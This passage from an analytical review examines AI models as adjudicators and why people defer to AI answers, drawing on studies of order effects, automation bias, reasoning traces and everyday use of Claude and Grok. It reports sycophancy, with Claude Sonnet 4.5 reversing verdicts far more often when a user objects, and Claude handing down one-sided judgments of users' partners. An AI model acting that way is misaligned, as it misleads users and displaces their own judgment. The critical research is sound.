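Being moved by a better advocate isn't necessarily a fault, since GPT-5.1 may have found legal points that GPT-4o missed. To test whether content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of the two a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. The effect was small, though, and statistically significant on its own in only one match-up. The advocates may have found most of the real arguments without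 the summary, so the small effect doesn't show that style accounted for the rest of the better advocate's advantage.

Strong models also tended to favor the same party when the advocates changed. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favored one party in 13 of the 15 appeals, and in six of those 13 that party had won in the real court. These appeals had divided experienced judges, so although six of 13 would be a poor score on easy cases, a verdict that differs from the court's can still be a judgment.

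### Order, and a user who disagrees

A low persuadability score can mean that a judge has a firm view, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores. But when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its verdict changed in 58% of trials, so it was no more consistent than if it had chosen at random. Mistral Small 3.2 picked whichever party came first only 35% of the time.

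The other judges changed their verdicts less often, with Gemini 3.1 Pro having the lowest rate, at 11%. Some of these changes are random. When Gemini received no arguments, it gave its usual verdict in a case 92% of the time. Two runs on the same case disagree when exactly one gives the unusual verdict, which would happen in at most about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08).

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order mattered for nearly every judge. But they compared the reversal rate with the 8% of single verdicts that were unusual, which understates how often two runs would differ by chance. Randomness alone may explain Gemini's 11% reversal rate, if adding arguments doesn't make its verdicts more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so randomness would explain a change in at most about 6% of pairs. Its verdict changed in 18%, so order very probably influenced it.

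They then tried one-sided persuasion. Each model first decided a case without any arguments. In one condition, it then received the same case afresh, with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In the other, it received the opposing argument as the user's reply to its verdict.

| Judge | Verdict changed when order was reversed | Most that randomness would explain | Changed by opposing argument in a fresh case | Changed by opposing argument as a user's reply |
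|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 13% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 6% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23% | 18% | 29% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 21% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 40% | 82% | 77% |

The arguments in the last two columns came from the same advocate and supported the same results, so a large gap between the columns is hard to attribute to the arguments' merits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way five times as often when the argument came from a user contradicting it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which training for helpfulness can produce. An objection shouldn't gain weight because it comes from the person the judge is talking to. Having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because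 there is no single user to please.

Gemini's low figures raise the opposite worry, that it responds too little to arguments. In cases that had split appeal judges, an argument from the strongest advocate changed its verdict only 7% to 10% of the time, no more often than randomness might. Its initial verdict may instead have already taken the opposing argument into account. The results with two advocates are some evidence that it does respond to arguments, because Gemini 3 Pro, the version in the main experiment, agreed with the stronger advocate in about two-thirds of the most lopsided match-ups.

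### Getting the result without the reasons

Tests that record only the winner do not show whether the stated reasons support the verdict. In the persuasion trials, a model occasionally wrote reasons favoring one party and then named the other the winner. An exam for people who want to decide real appeals tests reasons better because most of the marks are for the justification.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Its candidates take a 50-question test of legal knowledge and then have two hours to write a ruling on a set of facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how three models took both parts shortly after the human candidates, under the same time limits and with software that searched statutes and past rulings for them. The models were GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025, and Bielik 2.6,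 a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

On the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 got 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude got 40%, but only because limits on how fast the team could query it left 20 questions unanswered. All three models failed the written ruling, which required at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official jury gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, with zero for each model's use of legal provisions. The jury thought Claude had reached a largely correct result, but its reasons contradicted one another and it cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 had addressed a legal problem that the case didn't contain.

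The models could apply simple standards. On 101 earlier appeals, GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions about formal matters, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body, with an average accuracy of 98.6%. But it couldn't choose the provisions that governed a dispute and reason from them to a result.

Karp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and asked it to grade the rulings. It gave Claude 90 points, GPT-4.1 88 and Bielik 85, including 28 points each for the legal provisions, where the jury had given zero. It put Bielik only three points below GPT-4.1, while the jury put it 29 below. This is the clearest case here of a model being given the standard and failing to apply it. The rulings looked professional, and the jury's first impression was also favorable, but its members changed their minds when they read closely.

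The exam involved a single case and one attempt per model, and the grader dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do. According to the paper, the jury faulted Claude for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case required one. These criticisms can't both be right about the same case, so either the jury made a mistake or the paper misreports what it said.

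### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) varied the grounds for a verdict separately, which the news-rating study did not do. They gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case is a simulated appeal by a defendant in an international war crimes trial. The file portrays him either sympathetically or not, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. Using all four combinations separates the effect of each factor from that of the other.

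Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Human judges and students had taken part in the same experiment. The judges showed the reverse pattern, while the students resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran, who call GPT-4o a formalist judge, tried changing its instructions to make it decide more like the human judges, but this did not work.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o was sensitive to a reason, because its verdict followed what a legal standard makes relevant. It also fits poorly with the claim that models only imitate how people decide, at least if the people are judges. But whether GPT-4o or the judges did better depends on whether sympathy was a reason in this case. If the law left no room for it, the judges let an irrelevant portrait influence them. If the law left room, or if the portrait bore on how severe the outcome would be, they noticed something that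 GPT-4o ignored. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, lean toward the second reading and want AI to support human judgment without trying to reproduce all of it.

The experiment therefore shows that a model's verdict can follow a standard, but it can't show which standard a judge should follow. Precedent is probably the easier of the two for a model to respond to, because it is in the file as text and the model only has to compare one decision with another.

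### How consistent are people?

To assess models fairly on these results, we need to know how human judges do on similar tests. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported the sentences that about 50 US federal judges proposed from identical files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

Those were different judges disagreeing with one another. A model whose verdict changes with the order of the arguments is more like one person who judges the same evidence twice and reaches different conclusions. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had examined about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their definite conclusions. The 10% that changed is close to Gemini's 11%, although the examiners saw exactly the same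 prints both times, and a fingerprint match is usually more clear-cut than an appeal that split a court.

Irrelevant information also affects people's judgments. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked US magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion, which claimed that the damages were below the $75,000 needed to bring the case in federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000.

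Recent models appear to resist at least one kind of irrelevant cue better than people do. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments were labeled as written by a human or by an AI, and these labels biased the people's ratings more than the models'. This is consistent with the finding about Claude and disagreeing users, because a label on someone else's comment doesn't pressure the model to agree with anybody.

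A model's verdicts sometimes depending on order or wording doesn't show that it isn't judging, because the sentencing judges and fingerprint examiners were also inconsistent and they were still judging. But the amount of inconsistency matters. GPT-5 nano reversed its verdicts so often that they can hardly have depended on which argument was better, while the large 2026 set-ups mostly gave the same verdict in both orders.

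The quirks of fifty judges partly offset one another across a court system, although that doesn't help the defendant who gets 20 years. If an agency used one model for every appeal, a preference for whichever party was presented second would affect all the appeals in the same direction. But the agency could have the model decide each appeal twice, with the parties in opposite orders and no memory of the first attempt, and send the cases where the verdict changed to an official. The official would receive about one in nine of these hard appeals with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than half with GPT-5 nano.

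## What makes people defer to an automated answer?

Sending doubtful cases to an official helps only if the official is willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists began studying this willingness long before chatbots existed, using cockpit instruments and statistical forecasts.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a very reliable but imperfect computerized aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it often missed the event, while students without it usually noticed. When it gave a wrong instruction, many students followed it even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's cue, or its silence, in place of other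 evidence.

Two later findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported "algorithm aversion". People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". People estimating things like a song's popularity gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

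The results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's had seen none. The preference for algorithms in Logg's experiments was also weaker among professional forecasters and when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, likewise concludes that people are not simply averse to algorithms or fond of them. They may underuse a good system because it is opaque or threatens their autonomy, and rely too much on a bad one. Chatbot users are usually more like Logg's participants, because a wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject looks much like a right one.

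### Following wrong answers and right ones

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to find out how often people adopt a chatbot's mistakes. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

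The second figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Out of every 100 puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people adopted its answer on about 42 but got only about 14 fewer right than participants without it.

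Even this chatbot was worth having on average. If it is right in a share q of cases, its users' accuracy is

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

This exceeds 45.8% whenever q is above about 36%, if people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it scored about 51%. Their confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

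So someone who follows a wrong answer has not necessarily relied on the source too much. Relying on a source is warranted when it does better than the person could do otherwise, even though some of its answers will be wrong. People over-rely on a source when they follow it despite having better evidence, or being able to get it with reasonable effort. The students who ignored their gauges over-relied on the aid. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which many participants also over-relied on AI advice. They had a financial incentive to decide well, yet they followed advice that contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often cost them money, and sometimes cost other people money.

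Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they recorded people's answers, which would be the same whether someone copied the chatbot or read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. They also write that surrender is not inherently irrational. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were a clean demonstration and not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

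Time pressure does not seem to explain the effect. In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Yet people under the limit opened the chat no more often than people without one, and when they did, they followed wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the limit).

### Confidence, length and the first person

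Most users can judge a chatbot's answer only by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. In the first round, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations of their answers to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

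The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach the readers. On the exam questions, the readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

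In the second round, Steyvers and colleagues had 179 other people read rewritten explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in a long version, a short version or one with no reasons. Wording and length both strongly affected how much people believed the answer, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with the long explanations (about 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. People seem to have treated the amount of explanation as evidence that the answer was right.

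A first-person expression of doubt may reduce deference more than an impersonal one. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The experiment varied only how the system expressed doubt, so it does not show that "I" makes a confident answer more believable.

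*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty and that people relied on their wrong answers as a result. More recent models sometimes refer people elsewhere. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on their health advice, and 57% of the replies pointed to an outside authority such as a doctor. But they examined only replies to challenges, so it isn't clear how often models refer users who don't object.

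### Sources and citations

When an answer includes a citation, a reader may follow the link and find that the source does not support the answer, or may take the link itself as a sign that someone has checked.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

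The sources in that experiment came from real AI search tools and were often related to the question. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) also tested random citations. People trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even irrelevant ones, but trusted them less after checking the citations. The two experiments suggest that opening the sources protects people, who may otherwise be misled by them.

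Explanations can also help readers catch errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these contradictions arose naturally, so something else about those three questions could have contributed.

### Showing the reasoning

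A reasoning trace could help a reader spot a mistake even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basic science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

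| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't support this well. People who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and two points more of the wrong ones. The trace group judged as accurately as the group that saw both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call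 false trust, was highest with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% with the trace. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six or eight points between groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment's evidence that traces make people accept more answers is stronger than its evidence that traces make people worse at judging answers.

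A reasoning trace can do more harm when the reader knows something the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and Gemini 2.5 Pro both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered most to the correct decision, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Each participant made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

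With the extra rating, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long version. Showing the reasoning therefore raised agreement by about four percentage points, even though people knew the AI was missing a crucial fact. They did take the missing fact into account, since all the groups agreed with the AI much less than before.

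The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2% in the group without reasoning and by 15.0% in the group with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues infer that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. Part of the gap may instead have arisen because seeing the reasoning had already slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, which left less room for improvement. Long reasoning had about the same effect as short reasoning, whereas in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations increased confidence. Chen and colleagues' long version added more ways to reach the same recommendation, which may have given readers little that was new.

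### Labels, moral advice and legal advice

People's stated opinion of a source can differ from how they use its advice. In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse regardless of the label. Asking people whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will defer to it.

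In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found something similar for moral advice. ChatGPT sometimes produced arguments for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes arguments against it. They showed one of these arguments to each of several hundred Americans and then asked for a judgment. The advice shifted people's judgments about as much when they knew it came from a chatbot as when they thought it came from a human adviser. About 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Because the two groups read opposing arguments, the advice can't have moved both toward the right answer.

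Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Participants in the third experiment could tell the two apart better than chance, so the preference wasn't because they looked the same. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and the texts differed in content as well as style, so the model's advice may have been clearer.

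### Is it the human manner or the reputation?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why displayed reasoning might lead to deference. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment of its own. It points out that displayed reasoning often contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which encourage people to describe the system as thinking. People hand over a difficult judgment only to something they regard as able to judge, so this human-like presentation makes deference possible.

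A system's human-like presentation doesn't explain why people defer to it. We wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose, even though they can think. Lack and colleagues therefore call the human-like presentation "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". In their view, users defer because they believe the system knows more or reasons better than they do. They trace this belief to machines' old reputation for precision and to widely publicized claims that AI outperforms doctors, many of which rest on weak studies.

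Several experiments support the part about superiority. Chen and colleagues found that participants deferred less once they knew more than the AI. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, although they measured trust after the puzzles, so the reported trust may partly reflect how the puzzles went. Lack and colleagues describe a medical study in which an AI's explanation conflicted with known facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

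The part about human-like presentation is less secure. Skitka's flight aid did not reason aloud, and Logg's participants received only a number from an unseen algorithm, yet people deferred to both. Lack and colleagues could reply that their claim is about complex judgments, which people would not leave to a gauge. But some of Logg's participants were predicting how attracted one person would be to another, which is hardly mechanical. Human-like presentation may encourage deference without being necessary for it.

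The experiments on traces can't settle this, because a trace contains arguments as well as a human-like style. In a better test, researchers would show one group bare results and another group the same answers in the voice of someone thinking. They would tell half of each group that the system usually outperforms people like them, and the other half that it usually does worse. If Lack and colleagues are right, the thinking voice should increase deference mainly among people who believe the system is better.

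They recommend that developers and trainers discourage people from asking models for reasons. This would remove a source of unearned trust, but also the contradictions that helped Kim and colleagues' participants reject wrong answers. The effect of explanations may depend on the reader. Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

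### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost?

Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much honest expressions of doubt would help by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In these trials, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did no better when they then had to answer the exam questions themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one. Across all the exam questions, people who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

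How software displays uncertainty also affects how much people defer to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared several displays. People agreed with the AI more when the display marked the uncertainty of individual tokens. When it showed uncertainty for each relationship the answer described, they were less likely to open links or search the web, apparently because they relied on that information instead of checking.

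Another common proposal is to make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two related designs, in which users had to wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but users rated the most effective ones worst. They also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study always answered first, but the AI's reasoning still pulled them toward its recommendations, so answering first is only a partial safeguard.

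A system can also give only the considerations, without a verdict. Gajos and Lena Mamykina tried this in 2022 with choices about nutrition. People who received only an explanation and had to reach their own conclusion made better choices than people without help, and they also learned something about nutrition. People who received both an explanation and a recommendation also made better choices, but learned nothing. Reaching a conclusion takes extra work, though, which defeats the purpose if someone consulted the system to save time.

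Jessica Bo and colleagues compared warning people not to rely on the model, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving out the explicit answer. As Palod and colleagues summarize the results, such interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. People who become more suspicious of all the model's advice also reject its good advice.

Making people more skeptical of a system's answers can help when the system is often wrong but do harm when it is usually right. Many of these experiments deliberately used a system that was wrong half the time. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace and people who saw arguments on both sides each judged about 60% of answers correctly. If the model had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the group with the trace would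 have judged 73% correctly and the group with both sides 66%, because the second group rejected more right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90%.

Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback worked best. In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They also solved more puzzles without the chatbot, 64.2% against 42.4%, so part of the improvement came from thinking harder about the puzzles.

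Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a specially designed payment scheme reduced over-reliance without any change to the AI, though it warns that badly designed payments can make decisions worse. Feedback is harder to supply outside the laboratory, because people seldom learn within seconds whether a chatbot's advice was right, and a moral question may have no agreed answer.

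## How is authority handed over in everyday use of AI assistants?

In most experiments on deference, researchers choose the questions and decide how often the system will be wrong. In everyday use, people bring their own questions, and they sometimes ask the assistant to judge whether a partner is being manipulative or whether a post is true. Outsiders can rarely observe this, because most conversations with assistants are private and the companies that hold the records have a commercial interest in protecting their products.

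### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on its consumer website between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. They call these outcomes "disempowerment".

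Language models classified the 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, such as ordinary coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed long written instructions to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. It also described what the user and the assistant had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group. The phrases the summaries attribute to users are therefore typical wordings, not exact quotations.

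One of the scales measures how far users delegate value judgments. A conversation scores "none" if the assistant helps the user work out what matters to her. It can score "mild" if she asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant tells her flatly that it was. It scores "moderate" if the assistant regularly decides what is right or wrong for the user, or gives one very confident verdict on a major decision, such as telling a student to obey his parents and study engineering instead of art. In one "severe" example, a user asks more than 40 times whether she is a good person. What a partner secretly feels is a question of fact, so asking about it is rated under false beliefs instead.

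Another scale, "authority projection", measures whether users explicitly place the assistant above themselves. "You know better than me about nutrition" is mild, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" is severe. A user who always follows the assistant's advice but never says anything like this scores "none", even though that user is deferring to the assistant. The scale therefore measures professed submission, which is probably much rarer than deference.

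Anthropic's own summary of the study gives the rates at each level:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Users delegated value judgments at a moderate or severe level in about one conversation in 190. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 500,000 like this.

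The risk varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues report at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. They don't give separate topic rates for value judgments, but the summaries suggest that these judgments mostly concerned people in the user's life. Users asked things like "am I wrong" and "who is right", sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Claude had heard only one side, but it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame by percentages and told users to leave. Users rarely objected.

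### How far to trust the rates

The conversations were flagged for potential harm, whether or not any harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare them to a visit to a doctor, who also has power over what a patient believes and does but may use it well. They searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm from delegated actions in 0.018% of conversations and from false beliefs in 0.048%, but none from value judgments. The lack of signs for value judgments is weak evidence that no harm occurred, since a person who has adopted someone else's moral verdict may never notice, and one who does notice has no particular reason to go back and tell the assistant.

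The ratings also mix what users ask with what the assistant answers. A user who keeps pressing for a verdict can score "mild" even if the assistant handles every request well. One of the examples is a user who asks eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota. The mild rates are therefore a poor measure of how often Claude makes moral rulings.

One person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales to check the ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "mild" every time would come within one level of everything except the severe cases.

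Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to errors. A rate of 1 in 2,100 amounts to about 714 severe cases of delegated value judgment, out of the 110,233 conversations that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in every 154 of these conversations, all 714 could be false positives. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential.

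Some errors got through in the figures for authority projection. Severe cases were more than twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd. The researchers grouped the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe. In the largest group, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the next largest, the hierarchy was reversed and users made Claude call *them* "Master", although under the instructions such conversations should be rated "none". Others involved role-play, or programming files with comments like "Problem solved, my master". These conversations are weak evidence of how people come to trust an assistant's judgment.

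All the conversations came from one company's users, and a Claude model rated conversations with other Claude models. Other assistants behave differently and attract different people. The researchers published their instructions, so another company could run the same analysis on its own records.

### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in conversations that users had sent to the company by rating them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

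A shift toward personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued gradually for months afterwards. Different people may also be leaving ratings. If better models gave users fewer failed tasks to complain about, personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample even without anyone relying on Claude more. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

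Flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and across topics, so the difference isn't just due to programmers giving lower ratings. But a rating applies to the whole conversation, and someone who stays for 100 exchanges presumably likes it overall. Nobody showed these users an alternative reply that left the decision to them, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they would have liked it less. The ratings do show that most of these users had no complaint at the time, so a company that relied on ratings to detect the problem would miss it.

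Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Low ratings were to be expected, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

### Search summaries and Grok

Many people receive a model's verdict without opening an assistant, because search engines now place a generated summary above the results. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On visits to pages with a summary, they clicked a source link inside it about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

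Very few readers check a summary by opening its sources. Some of the others will have ignored the summary, and some only wanted a simple fact, such as a film's running time, so not checking doesn't mean they believed it. The gap between 8% and 15% may also partly reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. But in experiments, citations have raised trust among people who never opened them, so links may make a summary more convincing even when they go unopened.

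On the social network X, anyone can publicly ask Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to judge a post by tagging it in a reply and asking "is this true?" Its answer appears in the thread within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to classify the purpose of 169,137 requests made to Grok from March to May 2025. About 18% asked Grok to verify something, 37% asked for other information, and 12.5% were part of debates, including questions like "Who is right?". Four-fifths of all requests were replies in existing threads, so people mostly called on Grok in response to another person's post.

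They describe adoption as shallow because 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. But the data are a random sample of Grok's replies, so someone who asked it ten questions could easily appear in it only once. Their finding that the replies usually reached small audiences is more reliable. It suggests that Grok mostly settles questions for the person asking and perhaps a few others in the thread, and rarely for the public.

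People who ask Grok a question aren't always deferring to it. *Fact-check?* notes that some users tag it to mock the person who posted. A user who has already made up his mind may want a ruling to use against an opponent. He treats Grok as an authority over other people without giving up his own judgment.

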